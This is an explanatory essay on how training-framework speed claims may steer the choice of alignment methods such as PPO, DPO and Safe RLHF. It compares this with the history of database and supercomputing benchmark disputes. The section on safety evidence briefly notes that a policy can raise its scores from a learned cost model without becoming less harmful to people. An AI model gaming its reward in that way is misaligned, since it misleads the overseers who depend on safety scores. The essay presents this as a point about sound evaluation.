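# How training-infrastructure efficiency claims steer which alignment methods get adopted

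## What alignment training computes and how its speed is measured

Alignment training is a late stage of building a language model. A developer takes a model that can already write fluent text and adjusts it so that its answers follow human preferences, rules or safety constraints. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, a second model trained on human judgments scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to produce answers that score well. The classic algorithm for this adjustment is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO requires a lot of computation, and researchers have proposed several replacements that need less.

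Alignment methods run on software called training frameworks, such as verl, OpenRLHF and TRL. A framework spreads the work over many graphics processors (GPUs), and its developers often publish comparisons in which it runs several times faster than its rivals. These claims may affect what teams expect to pay for training. If cost helps decide which alignment method a team uses, it also affects how the finished model behaves. Judging whether this happens requires knowing what the hardware does during a run and which parts of the run are timed.

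### One training step of PPO

A PPO run repeats the same step many times. Each step uses four models, usually language models with billions of parameters each (the adjustable numbers inside the network). *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind verl, divides the step into generation, preparation and training.

In the first step, generation, the policy (the model being trained, which many papers call the actor) receives a batch of prompts and writes a response, called a rollout, to each. It produces each rollout one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every token depends on those before it. More GPUs allow more rollouts to be generated in parallel, but as Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, no amount of parallel scoring or training removes this sequential dependence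 within a single rollout.

In the next step, scoring, the reward model processes each prompt with its finished response and returns one number. Its developers trained it beforehand on answers that people had ranked, and it stays fixed during the run. The value model, or critic, processes the same text but predicts the reward still to come at every token of the response.

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before the run. It computes how probable each token of the rollout would have been under the old parameters, and the training objective charges the policy for the difference. This charge is the KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives its purpose as preventing excessive drift; without it, a policy can wander into text that scores well and reads badly. In the version that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, write out, each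 token earns

−β × log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the reference model)

and the last token earns the reward model's score on top. Suppose the policy gave some token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gave it 0.20. The logarithm of the ratio is about 0.41, so with β at 0.1 the token costs the policy 0.04.

Last, the algorithm updates the policy and the value model. For each token it computes an advantage, meaning how much better things went than the value model had predicted. If the prediction was 1.2 before the token above and 1.5 after it, the simplest estimate of the advantage is 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.04 = 0.26, and the update makes that token more probable. PPO also limits how much one batch can change the policy. With the limit Dai and colleagues set, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 10% higher than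 when the policy generated the rollout. The update also moves the value model's predictions towards the batch's rewards.

Most of the computation outside generation comes from the two models being trained. Frozen models run only one forward pass through the text, while trained models also run a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the result. Besta and colleagues count the backward pass as roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass.

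### Which models the other methods need

The value model is the obvious component to remove, since it is about as large as the policy and also needs training. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removes it and has the policy write a second response to each prompt, always choosing the most probable token. The reward for that second response replaces the value model's prediction. A PPO step requires one round of generation and two model updates, while a ReMax step requires two rounds of generation and one update. In the paper's experiments, a round of generation took less time than a model update, so ReMax was faster. With very long responses, it could lose that advantage.

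Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also works without a value model; it compares several rollouts for the same prompt. Its reward can come from a neural reward model or, for mathematics or code, from a rule-based checker that matches the answer against a known solution or runs the program against tests. Some versions also drop the reference model and the KL penalty. In *GPG*, Chu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for this simpler setup, saying that value models, reference models and KL control make training complex and expensive.

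Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the most from the training run. It uses no rollouts or reward model, and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, with the reference model as a point of comparison. Producing and labelling those answers still takes work, but the timed run does not include it. Besta and colleagues note that DPO cannot directly explore behaviour that the dataset does not contain.

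Safe RLHF extends PPO with a cost model, which scores how harmful each response is, separately from how helpful it is. Training keeps the expected harm under a limit. The number of added models depends on the implementation. Sheng and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as PPO plus one cost model, but the training script published by PKU-Alignment, the group behind the method, also loads a second value model that predicts cost instead of reward.

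### A memory example with 7 billion parameters

A method's memory use determines the minimum number of GPUs it needs. The usual way to count this memory comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into GPU memory. *ZeRO* assumes mixed-precision training with Adam, a common rule for updating parameters. Each trained parameter then takes 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter in 16-bit form, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer, which keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages at 4 bytes each. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for each 16-bit parameter.

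A trained model of 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB, and a frozen one takes 14 GB. If every model in the run is that size, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Trained | Forward pass only | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model | reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
| ReMax | policy | reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a neural reward model | policy | reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
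| DPO | policy | reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a rule-based checker and no reference model | policy | none | 112 GB |
| Safe RLHF with one value model | policy, value model | reward, cost and reference models | 266 GB |
| Safe RLHF with a second value model for cost | policy, two value models | reward, cost and reference models | 378 GB |

A separate count by Li and colleagues supports the convention. For Llama-2-7B, which has 6.74 billion parameters, they calculated 12.55 GB for the parameters, 12.55 GB for the gradients and 75.31 GB for the optimizer. The total is 100.41 GB in binary gigabytes, almost exactly 16 bytes per parameter. Their totals for whole methods, 319 GB for PPO and 172 GB for ReMax, are higher than those in the table, mainly because they include activations, the intermediate results that a backward pass needs.

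The table omits activations, which can take more memory than everything it counts. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Rajbhandari and colleagues give 24 GB under the 16-byte rule, plus about 60 GB of activations at a batch of 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens. Recomputing activations instead of storing them reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by a third. The table also omits the cache that a policy fills while it generates. The number of bytes per parameter varies too. Sheng and colleagues keep gradients in 32-bit form, which brings the total to about 18 bytes per trained parameter and 280 GB for PPO. The table's figures are therefore useful for ranking methods, but they are a poor guide to how much hardware to order.

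A frozen cost model adds 14 GB to PPO's memory use, an increase of less than 6%, while the second value model adds 112 GB. The safety signal itself therefore takes little memory. Whether Safe RLHF needs much more memory than PPO depends on the version, so a comparison means little unless it specifies which one was used.

### Throughput, speedup and time to quality

Throughput is work done per unit of time. Sheng and colleagues compute it as the number of tokens in a batch, counting both prompts and responses, divided by the time one full step takes. Their test batch held 1,024 prompts of 1,024 tokens, each with a response of the same length, so a 100-second step would give a throughput of about 21,000 tokens per second. The measure counts prompt and response tokens equally, but a model can process a prompt all at once and has to generate its response token by token. Long prompts with short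 responses therefore raise any system's throughput, and two figures are comparable only if the prompt and response lengths are the same.

Speedup is the baseline's time divided by the new system's time for the same work. The baseline is a specific version and configuration of a system, and the configuration can change the result considerably. Li and colleagues report that ReMax ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO, taking 1.8 hours against 2.9 for one pass through the data on four 80 GB GPUs. PPO fit on those GPUs only if it moved optimizer data to the computer's main memory, which is slow, while ReMax fit without doing so. When both methods used main memory, ReMax took 2.0 hours and the speedup fell to 1.45. Both figures are valid, but the larger one includes the benefit of fitting on the hardware, which a team with bigger GPUs might not see.

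Time to quality is the time a run needs to reach a fixed score. It equals the time per step multiplied by the number of steps. Throughput reflects only the time per step, so the two measures can rank systems differently. In a hypothetical example, systems A and B both process 2 million tokens per step.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 20,000 tokens per second | 25,000 tokens per second |
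| Time per step | 100 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Steps to reach the target score | 300 | 450 |
| Time to quality | 8 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours |

B has 1.25 times the throughput but finishes an hour and forty minutes later. To break even, it would have to reach the target within 375 steps. A system might need more steps because it trains on rollouts from an older version of the policy, which keeps GPUs busy. Batch size can have a similar effect. Rajbhandari and colleagues credit larger batches for part of their system's speed, but add in a footnote that very large batches can slow convergence.

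Framework comparisons often report only throughput because it takes little compute to measure. Sheng and colleagues average over five steps after ten warm-up steps, which is enough to time a step but not to show whether the policy learns as well as it would in another framework. Leaving out that comparison is harmless if both frameworks perform the same arithmetic on the same data, but readers usually have to trust that they do.

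### Comparing frameworks and comparing methods

A speed claim can rest on either of two kinds of experiment. The first runs one method, such as PPO, on two frameworks. The work is nominally the same, so throughput and speedup are meaningful measures of the difference between the frameworks. The second runs two methods, such as PPO and DPO, on one framework. Unlike PPO, DPO generates no text during training, so their tokens per second aren't comparable, and training times mean little unless the quality of the resulting models is also reported.

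Li and colleagues ran a comparison of the second kind on a modified version of the DeepSpeed-Chat framework. One pass took 2.9 hours with PPO, 1.8 with ReMax and 1.4 with DPO. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's answers to 805 prompts against those of the common starting model. The PPO model won 78.3% of the time, the ReMax model 81.4% and the DPO model 68.3%. DPO took about half as long as PPO, but its win rate was ten points lower. The test does not inherently favour speed or quality, but it comes from the inventors of ReMax and covers only one model size and one dataset. It also measures general answer quality, not safety.

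Both kinds of result could influence adoption, but in different ways. A fast framework attracts users, who will tend to use the methods it already includes because adding others means writing and debugging distributed code. NeMo-Aligner, one of the frameworks that Sheng and colleagues timed, did not support ReMax. This effect need not work against safety. In Sheng and colleagues' own framework, the main loop for PPO takes 8 lines of code, and Safe RLHF needs only 5 more.

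A comparison of methods influences adoption more directly, because it gives a team a reason to switch. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue against PPO, citing its computing requirements and sensitivity to settings. Cost can also prevent a method from being tested. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a paper on reducing PPO's memory use, has no experiments in which PPO trains all of a model's parameters, and gives extreme cost as the reason.

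### What would show that a chosen method is less safe

"Safer" here always refers to a measured result: a lower rate of harmful outputs, better resistance to attack, or compliance with a stated constraint. How much compute a method uses and how many models it involves are not evidence of whether it is safer. For example, PPO with a reward model uses four models, but if the reward model ignores harm, there is no particular reason to expect a safe policy.

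To produce good evidence, researchers would apply the competing methods to the same starting model, use data as similar as the methods allow, spend comparable effort on tuning, and run the same safety test on the resulting models. They would also report helpfulness, because a model that refuses every request has a harmful-output rate of zero.

The safety gain that can be credited to Safe RLHF depends on what it is compared with. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge responses on an evaluation set, and the share judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model to 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. Ordinary PPO might have achieved some of that gain. They also ran ordinary PPO from the same starting model, on responses from the first round, and found a much smaller improvement in harmlessness, with GPT-4 as judge. This comparison comes closer to isolating the method's effect, but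 the annotators for the PPO run gave a single overall preference instead of separate labels for helpfulness and harm, so the data changed along with the method.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses the third sense of the word by testing whether trained models meet a stated probabilistic limit on harm. It compares training methods on the same base models, which is the right design. However, the harm scores in its comparison plots come from a cost model that the researchers trained themselves, and a policy can learn to get better scores from such a model without becoming less harmful to people. Using human judges or new attacks would be a stronger test.

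Blaming an efficiency claim for a less safe model also requires evidence that the developer chose the method for its efficiency. The most direct evidence is the developer's own account of why it picked the method. The addition of a method's code to a framework is much weaker evidence, since it does not show that anyone used the method.

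## The DebitCredit dispute and the first database benchmark rules

In the early 1980s, buyers similarly could not compare database vendors' speed claims. Vendors advertised throughput in transactions per second (tps), but each chose its own transaction. Jim Gray, then a researcher at the computer maker Tandem, proposed a standard transaction and conditions for measuring it in *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (1985). He signed the paper "Anon et al." and credited two dozen people from universities, vendors and customers. According to DeWitt and Levine's *Not just correct, but correct and fast* (2008), Gray wrote nearly all of it himself, and the pseudonym protected the people who had supplied results.

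### What DebitCredit required

Gray modelled the test, DebitCredit, on a real purchase. In 1973 a large retail bank wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online, with a peak load of 100 transactions per second. One vendor bid $5 million, or $50,000 for each transaction per second, and another bid $25 million, or $250,000. The bank took the cheaper system.

A DebitCredit transaction is one deposit or withdrawal. The system reads a message from a teller's terminal, updates the customer's account, adds a line to a history file, updates the teller's and the branch's records, and replies to the terminal. It also commits the transaction, which makes all the changes permanent together. The system's rating is the number of these transactions it completes per second, subject to conditions on database size and response time, along with a cost figure.

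The scaling rule requires 100,000 accounts for every transaction per second (tps) a vendor claims, so a claim of 100 tps requires 10 million accounts. At 100 bytes each, those accounts take up 1 GB, while DeWitt and Levine note that computers of the time had 2 to 4 MB of main memory. Without the rule, a vendor could have shrunk the account file to fit in memory and avoided most of the slow disk reads that a real bank's system has to make. Fixed prompt and response lengths serve a similar purpose in a training benchmark.

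The response-time rule requires 95% of transactions to finish in under one second. A system can raise its throughput by letting requests queue up so that the hardware never sits idle, but tellers then have to wait. The rule excludes ratings achieved that way.

The cost measure is the five-year price of the vendor's hardware and software, including maintenance, divided by the tps rating. It stops a vendor from winning simply by adding machines. Gray and his co-authors illustrate this with a sorting test from the same paper. Tandem's cheapest configuration sorted a million records in about 30 minutes for $1.50, and they believed a 16-processor system could do it within ten minutes for about $15. The measure leaves out terminals, communication lines, programming and staff, and the paper puts it at only a tenth to a fifth of a system's real cost.

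Vendors supplied results on condition that Gray did not name their systems.

| System | tps | Cost per tps |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and Mean | 400 | $40,000 |
| Fast | 100 | $60,000 |
| Good | 50 | $80,000 |
| Common | 15 | $150,000 |
| Funny | 1 | $400,000 |

Gray and his co-authors acknowledged that these numbers had weaknesses. Typical customers reported three to five times the cost and a small fraction of the speed, probably because vendors tuned their systems perfectly for the test. The "leanest-meanest" system would have needed about six months of expert work to run DebitCredit. It also had no transaction logging, although the test required a duplicate log for recovery after a crash, so the best figures in the table seem to come from a system that didn't meet the benchmark's requirements.

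### How the TPC enforced the rules

When the DebitCredit definition was published, many vendors were already advertising results on TP1, a version of the bank transaction from IBM that ran as a batch job, without terminals or a network. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, writes that omitting these parts inflated the numbers and that nobody supervised the tests. From 1985 to 1988, vendors published claims on both TP1 and DebitCredit, often after deleting key DebitCredit requirements. Shanley's account does not name the offenders. It comes from the standards body that ended this period and draws on its founder's own history. Nambiar and colleagues describe the same practice and add that vendors sometimes ignored even requirements for correct results.

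Tandem took a different approach in 1987 when it announced 208 tps on a relational database. According to the TPC's tribute to Gray, it released a full disclosure report and had an outsider audit the run. The auditor was Tom Sawyer, a consultant. He and the industry analyst Omri Serlin proposed a formal benchmark that year combining DebitCredit and TP1, according to the TPC's *Tom Sawyer* (2002).

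On August 10, 1988, Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Tech Monitor, reporting on the launch, listed only seven founders and said their motive was irritation with IBM's proprietary RAMP-C benchmark.

The council published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. It kept the scaling rule but relaxed the response limit to two seconds for 90% of transactions. However, vendors now had to measure response time at the simulated terminal, so it included network delays. The specification (TPC, 1994 revision) also closed some less obvious loopholes. A measurement could last 15 minutes, but the same configuration had to be able to sustain the reported speed for eight hours. Vendors also could not extrapolate. If a system managed 9.13 tps within the time limit and 9.77 tps just outside it, the vendor had to report 9.13.

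Other rules required testers to show that the system worked correctly. They had to crash the machine under full load, restart it and check that every transaction it had confirmed was still in the database. DeWitt and Levine credit these tests with exposing many recovery bugs, even in mature products. In 1993 one vendor wanted to relax the rule that simultaneous transactions must not interfere with each other. Gray argued that the weaker setting allowed incorrect results, and the council kept the rule. MLPerf, a later benchmark for machine learning, has a comparable safeguard, since it measures how long a training run takes to reach a fixed quality score.

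Every TPC-A result came with a price and a full disclosure report, which rivals could check for violations, but at first they had nowhere to take a complaint. During 1990 and 1991 the TPC set up a procedure in which a technical board investigates challenges and the full council votes on them. The TPC removes results with major violations from its official list. In June 1991 the council also adopted rules on advertising, and it has sometimes fined companies for breaking them. The price requirement carried over to TPC-C, a later order-processing benchmark, whose specification requires anyone who cites a result to give the price per unit of throughput and the system's availability date (TPC, 2010).

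### Oracle's discrete transactions

The hardest test of this system came in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database purely to inflate its TPC-A results. Standish argued that a typical customer would never use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification exactly, and Shanley concedes that it had a point. The rules required commercially available software, and the option was part of the commercial product.

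In September 1993 the council responded with Clause 0.2, which bans any "benchmark special", a feature whose main purpose is to improve the benchmark result without helping real workloads. Since nobody can observe a vendor's purpose directly, the specification lists questions to weigh together: whether the vendor documents and supports the feature, whether the vendor discourages customers from using it, and whether it exploits the narrowness of the test. Unusual prices also count as evidence, including discounts of more than 25% on small orders. The council needs only a clear preponderance of evidence, not proof beyond reasonable doubt.

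The council also moved auditing earlier, so that a certified auditor had to approve a result before the vendor could submit or publicise it. It did this because withdrawing a result later would not undo the damage to competitors.

The ban took effect in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn all its results instead of testing the option against the new clause. The TPC never ruled on whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special. The rule evidently had some effect, but the case did not show how well the council could judge a disputed feature. DeWitt and Levine wrote in 2008 that rumours of benchmark specials were still common.

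### A laptop that ran 8,300 transactions per second

For the twentieth anniversary of DebitCredit, Gray and Levine (2005) ran the bank transaction on a laptop costing about $2,000 and reported the results in *Thousands of DebitCredit Transactions-Per-Second*. The laptop averaged 8,346 transactions per second (tps), about 80 times the load the bank had planned for in 1973. Their report includes a section headed "Why these tps results are bogus".

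The laptop held 10 million accounts. At 100,000 accounts per transaction per second, that is enough data for

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 tps.

To claim 8,300 tps, the scaling rule would have required

8,300 × 100,000 = 830,000,000 accounts,

or a bank with 830 million customers. At the standard 100 bytes each, the accounts alone would fill 83 GB, and Gray and Levine put the whole database at 420 GB. The laptop had 1 GB of memory and a 74 GB disk. Its accounts took up only about 250 MB, partly because Gray and Levine had also cut each record to about 25 bytes. Once the accounts were in memory, the laptop no longer read from the disk at all. With a properly scaled database, memory and disk would have limited the speed instead of the processor.

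The laptop also handled no terminal messages and kept its recovery log on the same disk as the data. During the runs it stalled for 20 to 30 seconds at a time while it wrote changes to disk. These stalls would have delayed fewer than 4% of the transactions, so the run could still have met a response-time limit that applies to only 90% of them. The 8,346 tps is an accurate measurement of a small database in memory, but it is about 83 times too high as a DebitCredit rating.

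Vendors still make this mistake, without Gray's disclaimer. TPC-C also ties the amount of data to the load, through the number of simulated warehouses. *Giving Benchmarks a Boat* (Jaffray, 2025) describes a vendor that claimed about 1.14 million transactions a minute with 5,000 warehouses, when the rules allow at most about 64,000 for that many. Jaffray thinks this was an accident, caused by a popular set of test scripts that departs from the specification.

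Some people defend such tests because every system ran the same load, and this defence has some merit if the only question is which system handles that load faster. Jaffray argues that it fails once a vendor calls the result TPC-C, because readers will then assume that the vendor kept to the agreed ratio of data to load.

### Licence terms that forbid publishing results

Many database licences forbid customers to publish their own test results, which removes an independent check on vendors. Such a term is usually called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 he and two colleagues published a comparison of commercial databases in which Oracle performed unusually poorly, as Luu recounts in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*. Luu repeats, as hearsay, that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, tried to get DeWitt fired. The effect on licences is better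 documented. DeWitt and Levine write that every database vendor except IBM added a ban on publishing benchmarks. Results then had to come from the vendors themselves, which made the TPC's audits more important.

Supporters of the clause argue that benchmarking is hard and that outsiders' mistakes will mislead customers. Small Datum's *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (2021) agrees that benchmarking is hard and that people will get it wrong, but calls using this to defend the clause a bad-faith argument. Jaffray's example supports the objection, since vendors also make serious mistakes and the clause stops only their critics from publishing benchmarks.

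Databricks, a data-processing company, dropped its DeWitt clause in November 2021, as Olsson and Xin (2021) announced in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*. SingleStore has also dropped its clause, but Dicken, in *Transparency in benchmarking*, still finds such restrictions in many cloud vendors' terms. The open-source licences of verl and OpenRLHF contain no such restriction, so anyone can publish a competing measurement of those frameworks.

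### Databricks and Snowflake

Six days before that post, Databricks had announced a world record on TPC-DS, the council's benchmark for analytical queries over large databases. Databricks (2021) reported in its disclosure document that the test used 256 servers and a 100-terabyte database, on a system costing $5,190,345. The TPC had audited this result. The press release announcing the record, carried as Datanami's *Databricks Lakehouse Takes the Lead in New Data Warehousing Benchmarks* (2021), also included a study by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center that had not gone through the TPC's process. The study found Databricks 2.7 times faster than its rival Snowflake and more than ten times cheaper.

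Snowflake's founders replied on November 12, 2021, in *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity*. They had run the 99 TPC-DS queries themselves and gotten much better figures.

| Run | Source of the figures | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks, as submitted to the TPC | Time audited; cost from Snowflake's post | 3,527 s | $275 |
| Snowflake, as Databricks reported it | Quoted in Snowflake's post | More than twice 3,760 s | $1,791 |
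| Snowflake, its own run | Snowflake, unaudited | 3,760 s | $267 |

The two cost figures for Snowflake differ by a factor of 6.7. Run time accounts for a factor of more than two, so the rest must come from the hourly price. Snowflake used the list price of its cheapest edition, $256 an hour, and said the benchmark needed no features from the more expensive one. Even by Snowflake's figures, Databricks was about 6% faster, but it was also 3% more expensive, far from a tenfold difference in cost.

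Snowflake's run also has weaknesses. The company reported the better of two successive runs and acknowledged that its results were not comparable with published TPC-DS results. It also claimed to beat Databricks with a larger configuration that finished in 2,597 seconds but was still in public preview, though it agreed in the same post that benchmarks should exclude preview features. But Snowflake published a script that lets anyone repeat the main test in about an hour for a few hundred dollars. A false run time for that test would have been easy to expose, so the reported time deserves more trust than the choice of price.

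Databricks stood by its results in another post on November 15, the opening of which is quoted by Curated SQL. No neutral body ruled on the comparison. An audit of Databricks' own run could not establish whether the Snowflake configuration was fair. Papers on training frameworks have the same weakness when the new system's developers also set up the baseline.

Similar disputes have continued. In June 2022 Databricks claimed a 30-fold price-performance advantage over Snowflake. Snowflake rejected the claim, which relied on an unpublished TPC-DS run, according to BigDATAwire's *Databricks Claims 30x Advantage in the Lakehouse, But Does It Hold Water?* (2022). In January 2026 the developers of Apache Sedona, software for geographic data, objected to a Databricks claim of "up to 17x faster performance" than their system. In *Spatial Query Benchmarking on Databricks with SpatialBench* (2026),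 they complained that Databricks had not disclosed the hardware's size or its cost, a measure Gray had asked for alongside speed in 1985.

Even official results are easy to misread. The TPC warns that results from different major versions of a benchmark are not comparable. It now ranks a Tencent system first at 100 terabytes, with almost 20 times the throughput of Databricks in 2021, but Tencent used version 4 of TPC-DS and Databricks used version 3.

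### Whether benchmarks steered product development

Several observers believe that the early TPC benchmarks changed the products they tested. IT Jungle (2004) judged that competitive benchmarks had probably driven processor, storage and database technology as much as customers' requirements had. DeWitt and Levine give the example of Sybase, which introduced stored procedures. These let the whole bank transaction run inside the database, with one round trip between the application and the database instead of four, and gave Sybase a significant speed advantage until its competitors added them. The example is better evidence that the benchmark led rivals to copy stored procedures than that it led Sybase to invent them.

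The scores alone don't show how much the benchmark improved products. The best TPC-A result rose from 33 tps to 3,692, but Shanley attributes the increase to poorly tuned early runs, better hardware and software, fixes for bugs that the test had exposed, and vendors learning how to score well on the test. Snowflake's founders, who say they took part in the benchmark wars of twenty years earlier, recall engineers adding special settings that gained a fraction of a percent and made products harder to use. They wrote this while disputing a rival's benchmark, so they had a reason to play down the benefits of benchmarking.

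The benchmarks may also have drawn work away from whatever they did not measure. DeWitt and Levine write that vendors concentrated on TPC-A and the simpler TPC-B for ten years and mostly neglected complex analytical queries. Query optimisation, the software's choice of how to carry out a query, hardly improved in that time, and Teradata, which specialised in analysis, came to dominate the market for very large data warehouses. DeWitt is not neutral, since he had helped design the benchmark that lost out to Gray's. In *Historical significance of TPC benchmarks* (2009), Monash Research is unsure whether the causation was as strict as DeWitt suggested, but agrees that mainstream databases still needed a great deal of improvement on analytical work in 2008.

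Monash Research credits TPC-A and TPC-B with spurring development in the 1990s, but admits that examples are hard to pin down because few vendors will say they built a feature for a score. It knew of little practically significant product work prompted by TPC-H, a later benchmark for analytical queries. A defender of TPC-H had offered only one example, a set of optimisations for running a single database on the Solaris operating system. In the 1990s the firm had warned its clients that poor TPC results would put them at a severe competitive disadvantage. If that pressure explains the difference, published speed figures change what developers build only when buyers use them to choose products, and the same condition would apply to teams choosing a training framework.

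## Misleading speedups in supercomputing and the reporting rules that followed

In supercomputing, scientists made many of the dubious speed claims themselves, often in peer-reviewed papers. Training frameworks resemble this case more than the database one, since their developers also publish comparisons as research. Around 1990, researchers wanted to show that massively parallel computers, which had thousands of modest processors, could compete with vector supercomputers such as the Cray, which had a few fast processors that applied each instruction to a whole row of numbers. Matching a Cray was often difficult. *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses* (Bailey, 1991) gave sarcastic advice on how to hide this difficulty, using methods that David Bailey, who worked on supercomputing at NASA's Ames Research Center, took from recent papers and talks.

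### The twelve ways

Six of Bailey's twelve ways matter most for machine learning, and two of those concern the baseline. The other six are using low-level code without mentioning it, increasing the problem size along with the machine size, extrapolating results to a machine nobody tested, reporting processor utilisation instead of run time, timing the competing program on a busy computer, and showing videos if nothing else works.

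Bailey's list starts with numerical precision. Many computers handle 32-bit numbers nearly twice as fast as 64-bit ones, so a researcher could nearly double a machine's apparent speed by comparing its 32-bit rate with a rival's 64-bit rate. *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (2009) describes an award-winning paper that never stated its precision where a reader would look for it. Bailey worked it out from a remark that each operand was four bytes long. He accepts 32-bit results if the researchers disclose the format and explain why it is precise enough. In machine learning the choice is usually between 32-bit, 16-bit and smaller formats, and the explanation matters just as much. Stanford DAWN's *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench* (2018) warns that reduced precision can prevent a training run from reaching a good result or make it take longer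 to reach one.

Another trick is to present the speed of a kernel, the computational core of a program, as the speed of the whole program. The whole program usually runs slower because it also has to load and move data. Suppose a training step takes 100 seconds, 60 of which are spent generating rollouts. A generation engine that is three times as fast cuts those 60 seconds to 20, which shortens the whole step from 100 seconds to 60, a speedup of 1.67x. Reporting the engine's 3x as the speedup of the training run would be wrong.

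Two of Bailey's satirical suggestions for misleading readers rely on weak baselines. One is to compare against a Cray running untuned code, remove any instructions that help it use its vector hardware, and imply that one processor represents the whole $25 million machine. The other is to compare against old code on an obsolete computer, such as the VAX 11/780. A training framework can become an obsolete baseline much faster than a computer, because its developers can release a faster version within weeks.

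Operation counts can also flatter a method. Supercomputer users often quoted speed in megaflops, millions of arithmetic operations per second, which rewards a program for doing unnecessary arithmetic. In a 2004 talk, Bailey cited a paper that computed a Fourier transform directly, which takes about 8n² operations for n data points, although the standard fast algorithm takes about 5n log₂ n. For 1,024 points, that is

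8 × 1,024² ≈ 8.4 million operations, against 5 × 1,024 × 10 = 51,200.

A machine running the direct method at 1,000 megaflops would need 8.4 milliseconds, while one running the fast algorithm at 100 megaflops would need 0.5 milliseconds, finishing 16 times sooner despite its lower rating. Bailey's remedy is to credit every system only with the operations that the best practical serial algorithm needs. Recomputing activations causes the same problem in training, because it raises a system's operation count without training the model any faster.

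Researchers sometimes changed the algorithm to suit the machine. Bailey's example is explicit solvers for differential equations, which keep a parallel computer busy but can take many more steps than other solvers to reach an answer. High throughput therefore does not guarantee a short time to quality. According to Stanford DAWN, larger batches and asynchronous updates can have the same effect in deep learning, and such changes can interact in ways that make total training time hard to predict.

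### A plot with almost no measurements

Bailey's later work includes two plots from published papers, without naming the papers' authors. One has four curves for a fluid dynamics program, two for a parallel computer and two for a vector computer, and the parallel machine appears faster at every problem size. According to the paper's text, however, the author had run the parallel program on a machine one-eighth of full size and multiplied up the results. The two vector curves were straight lines, so the author had almost certainly extended each from a single measurement. One of the vector programs was untuned, and the plot appeared to compare 32-bit speed with 64-bit speed. In the 2004 talk Bailey estimated that at most four points on the four curves were real timings, and by 2009 he had lowered this estimate to two.

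The other plot compares run times for a defence program. Here the original paper also printed the numbers.

| Objects | Parallel computer | Vector computer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 min 18 s | 16 s |
| 160 | 15 min 7 s | 2 min 11 s |
| 990 | 21 min 32 s | 19 min |
| 9,600 | 31 min 36 s | 3 h 11 min 50 s (estimated) |

The vector machine was faster at every size the researchers timed on both computers, even though its code was untuned. The parallel machine's sixfold advantage at 9,600 objects depends entirely on an estimate. On the plot, however, a straight line to that last point takes up most of the width, and the other measurements are crowded at the left edge.

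Honest projections can also be far off. In *Twelve Ways To Fool The Masses When Giving Parallel-In-Time Results*, Götschel, Minion and colleagues (2020) deliberately produced misleading results for methods that divide a simulation's time span among processors. In one test with 20 processors, they estimated a speedup of 7.1 from iteration counts (100 ÷ 14). The measured speedup was only 2.4, with the serial version taking 44.3 seconds and the parallel one 18.3. In another test, they made the baseline do 32 times as many time steps as it needed and got an estimated speedup of 6.2. With a sensible number of steps, the best they could get was 1.8.

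Bailey's examples show that reviewers let serious problems through, but he picked them from his own files. He wrote in 2009 that such cases were "somewhat isolated" and that he saw no evidence of a problem out of control. A random sample was needed to find out how common poor reporting was.

### Hoefler and Belli's survey of 120 papers

*Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015) examined a random sample of 120 papers from three leading conferences, which it did not name. The sample included ten papers from each conference for each year from 2011 to 2014. Hoefler and Belli excluded 25 papers to which their criteria did not apply, leaving 95.

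Of the 95 papers, 79 named the processor model, but 63% omitted the compiler version and settings, which can change a program's speed considerably. Only seven papers made their code available online. Only 17 reported how much results varied between runs, so readers of the other 82% could not tell whether an improvement might be due to chance. Of the 39 papers that reported speedups, 15 did not give the baseline's actual speed.

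These figures measure what researchers reported, and a paper with missing details may still have correct results. But a speedup reported without the baseline's absolute speed is almost impossible to check, because readers can't tell whether the baseline was unusually slow.

Hoefler and Belli proposed twelve reporting rules. For speedups, researchers should give the baseline's absolute performance and state whether it was the best serial program or the parallel program running on one processor. The choice matters because a parallel program carries overhead even on one processor, which Bailey put at around 20% in some cases. If the best serial program takes 100 seconds, and the parallel program takes 120 seconds on one processor and 10 seconds on many, the speedup is 10 against the serial program and 12 against the parallel program on one processor.

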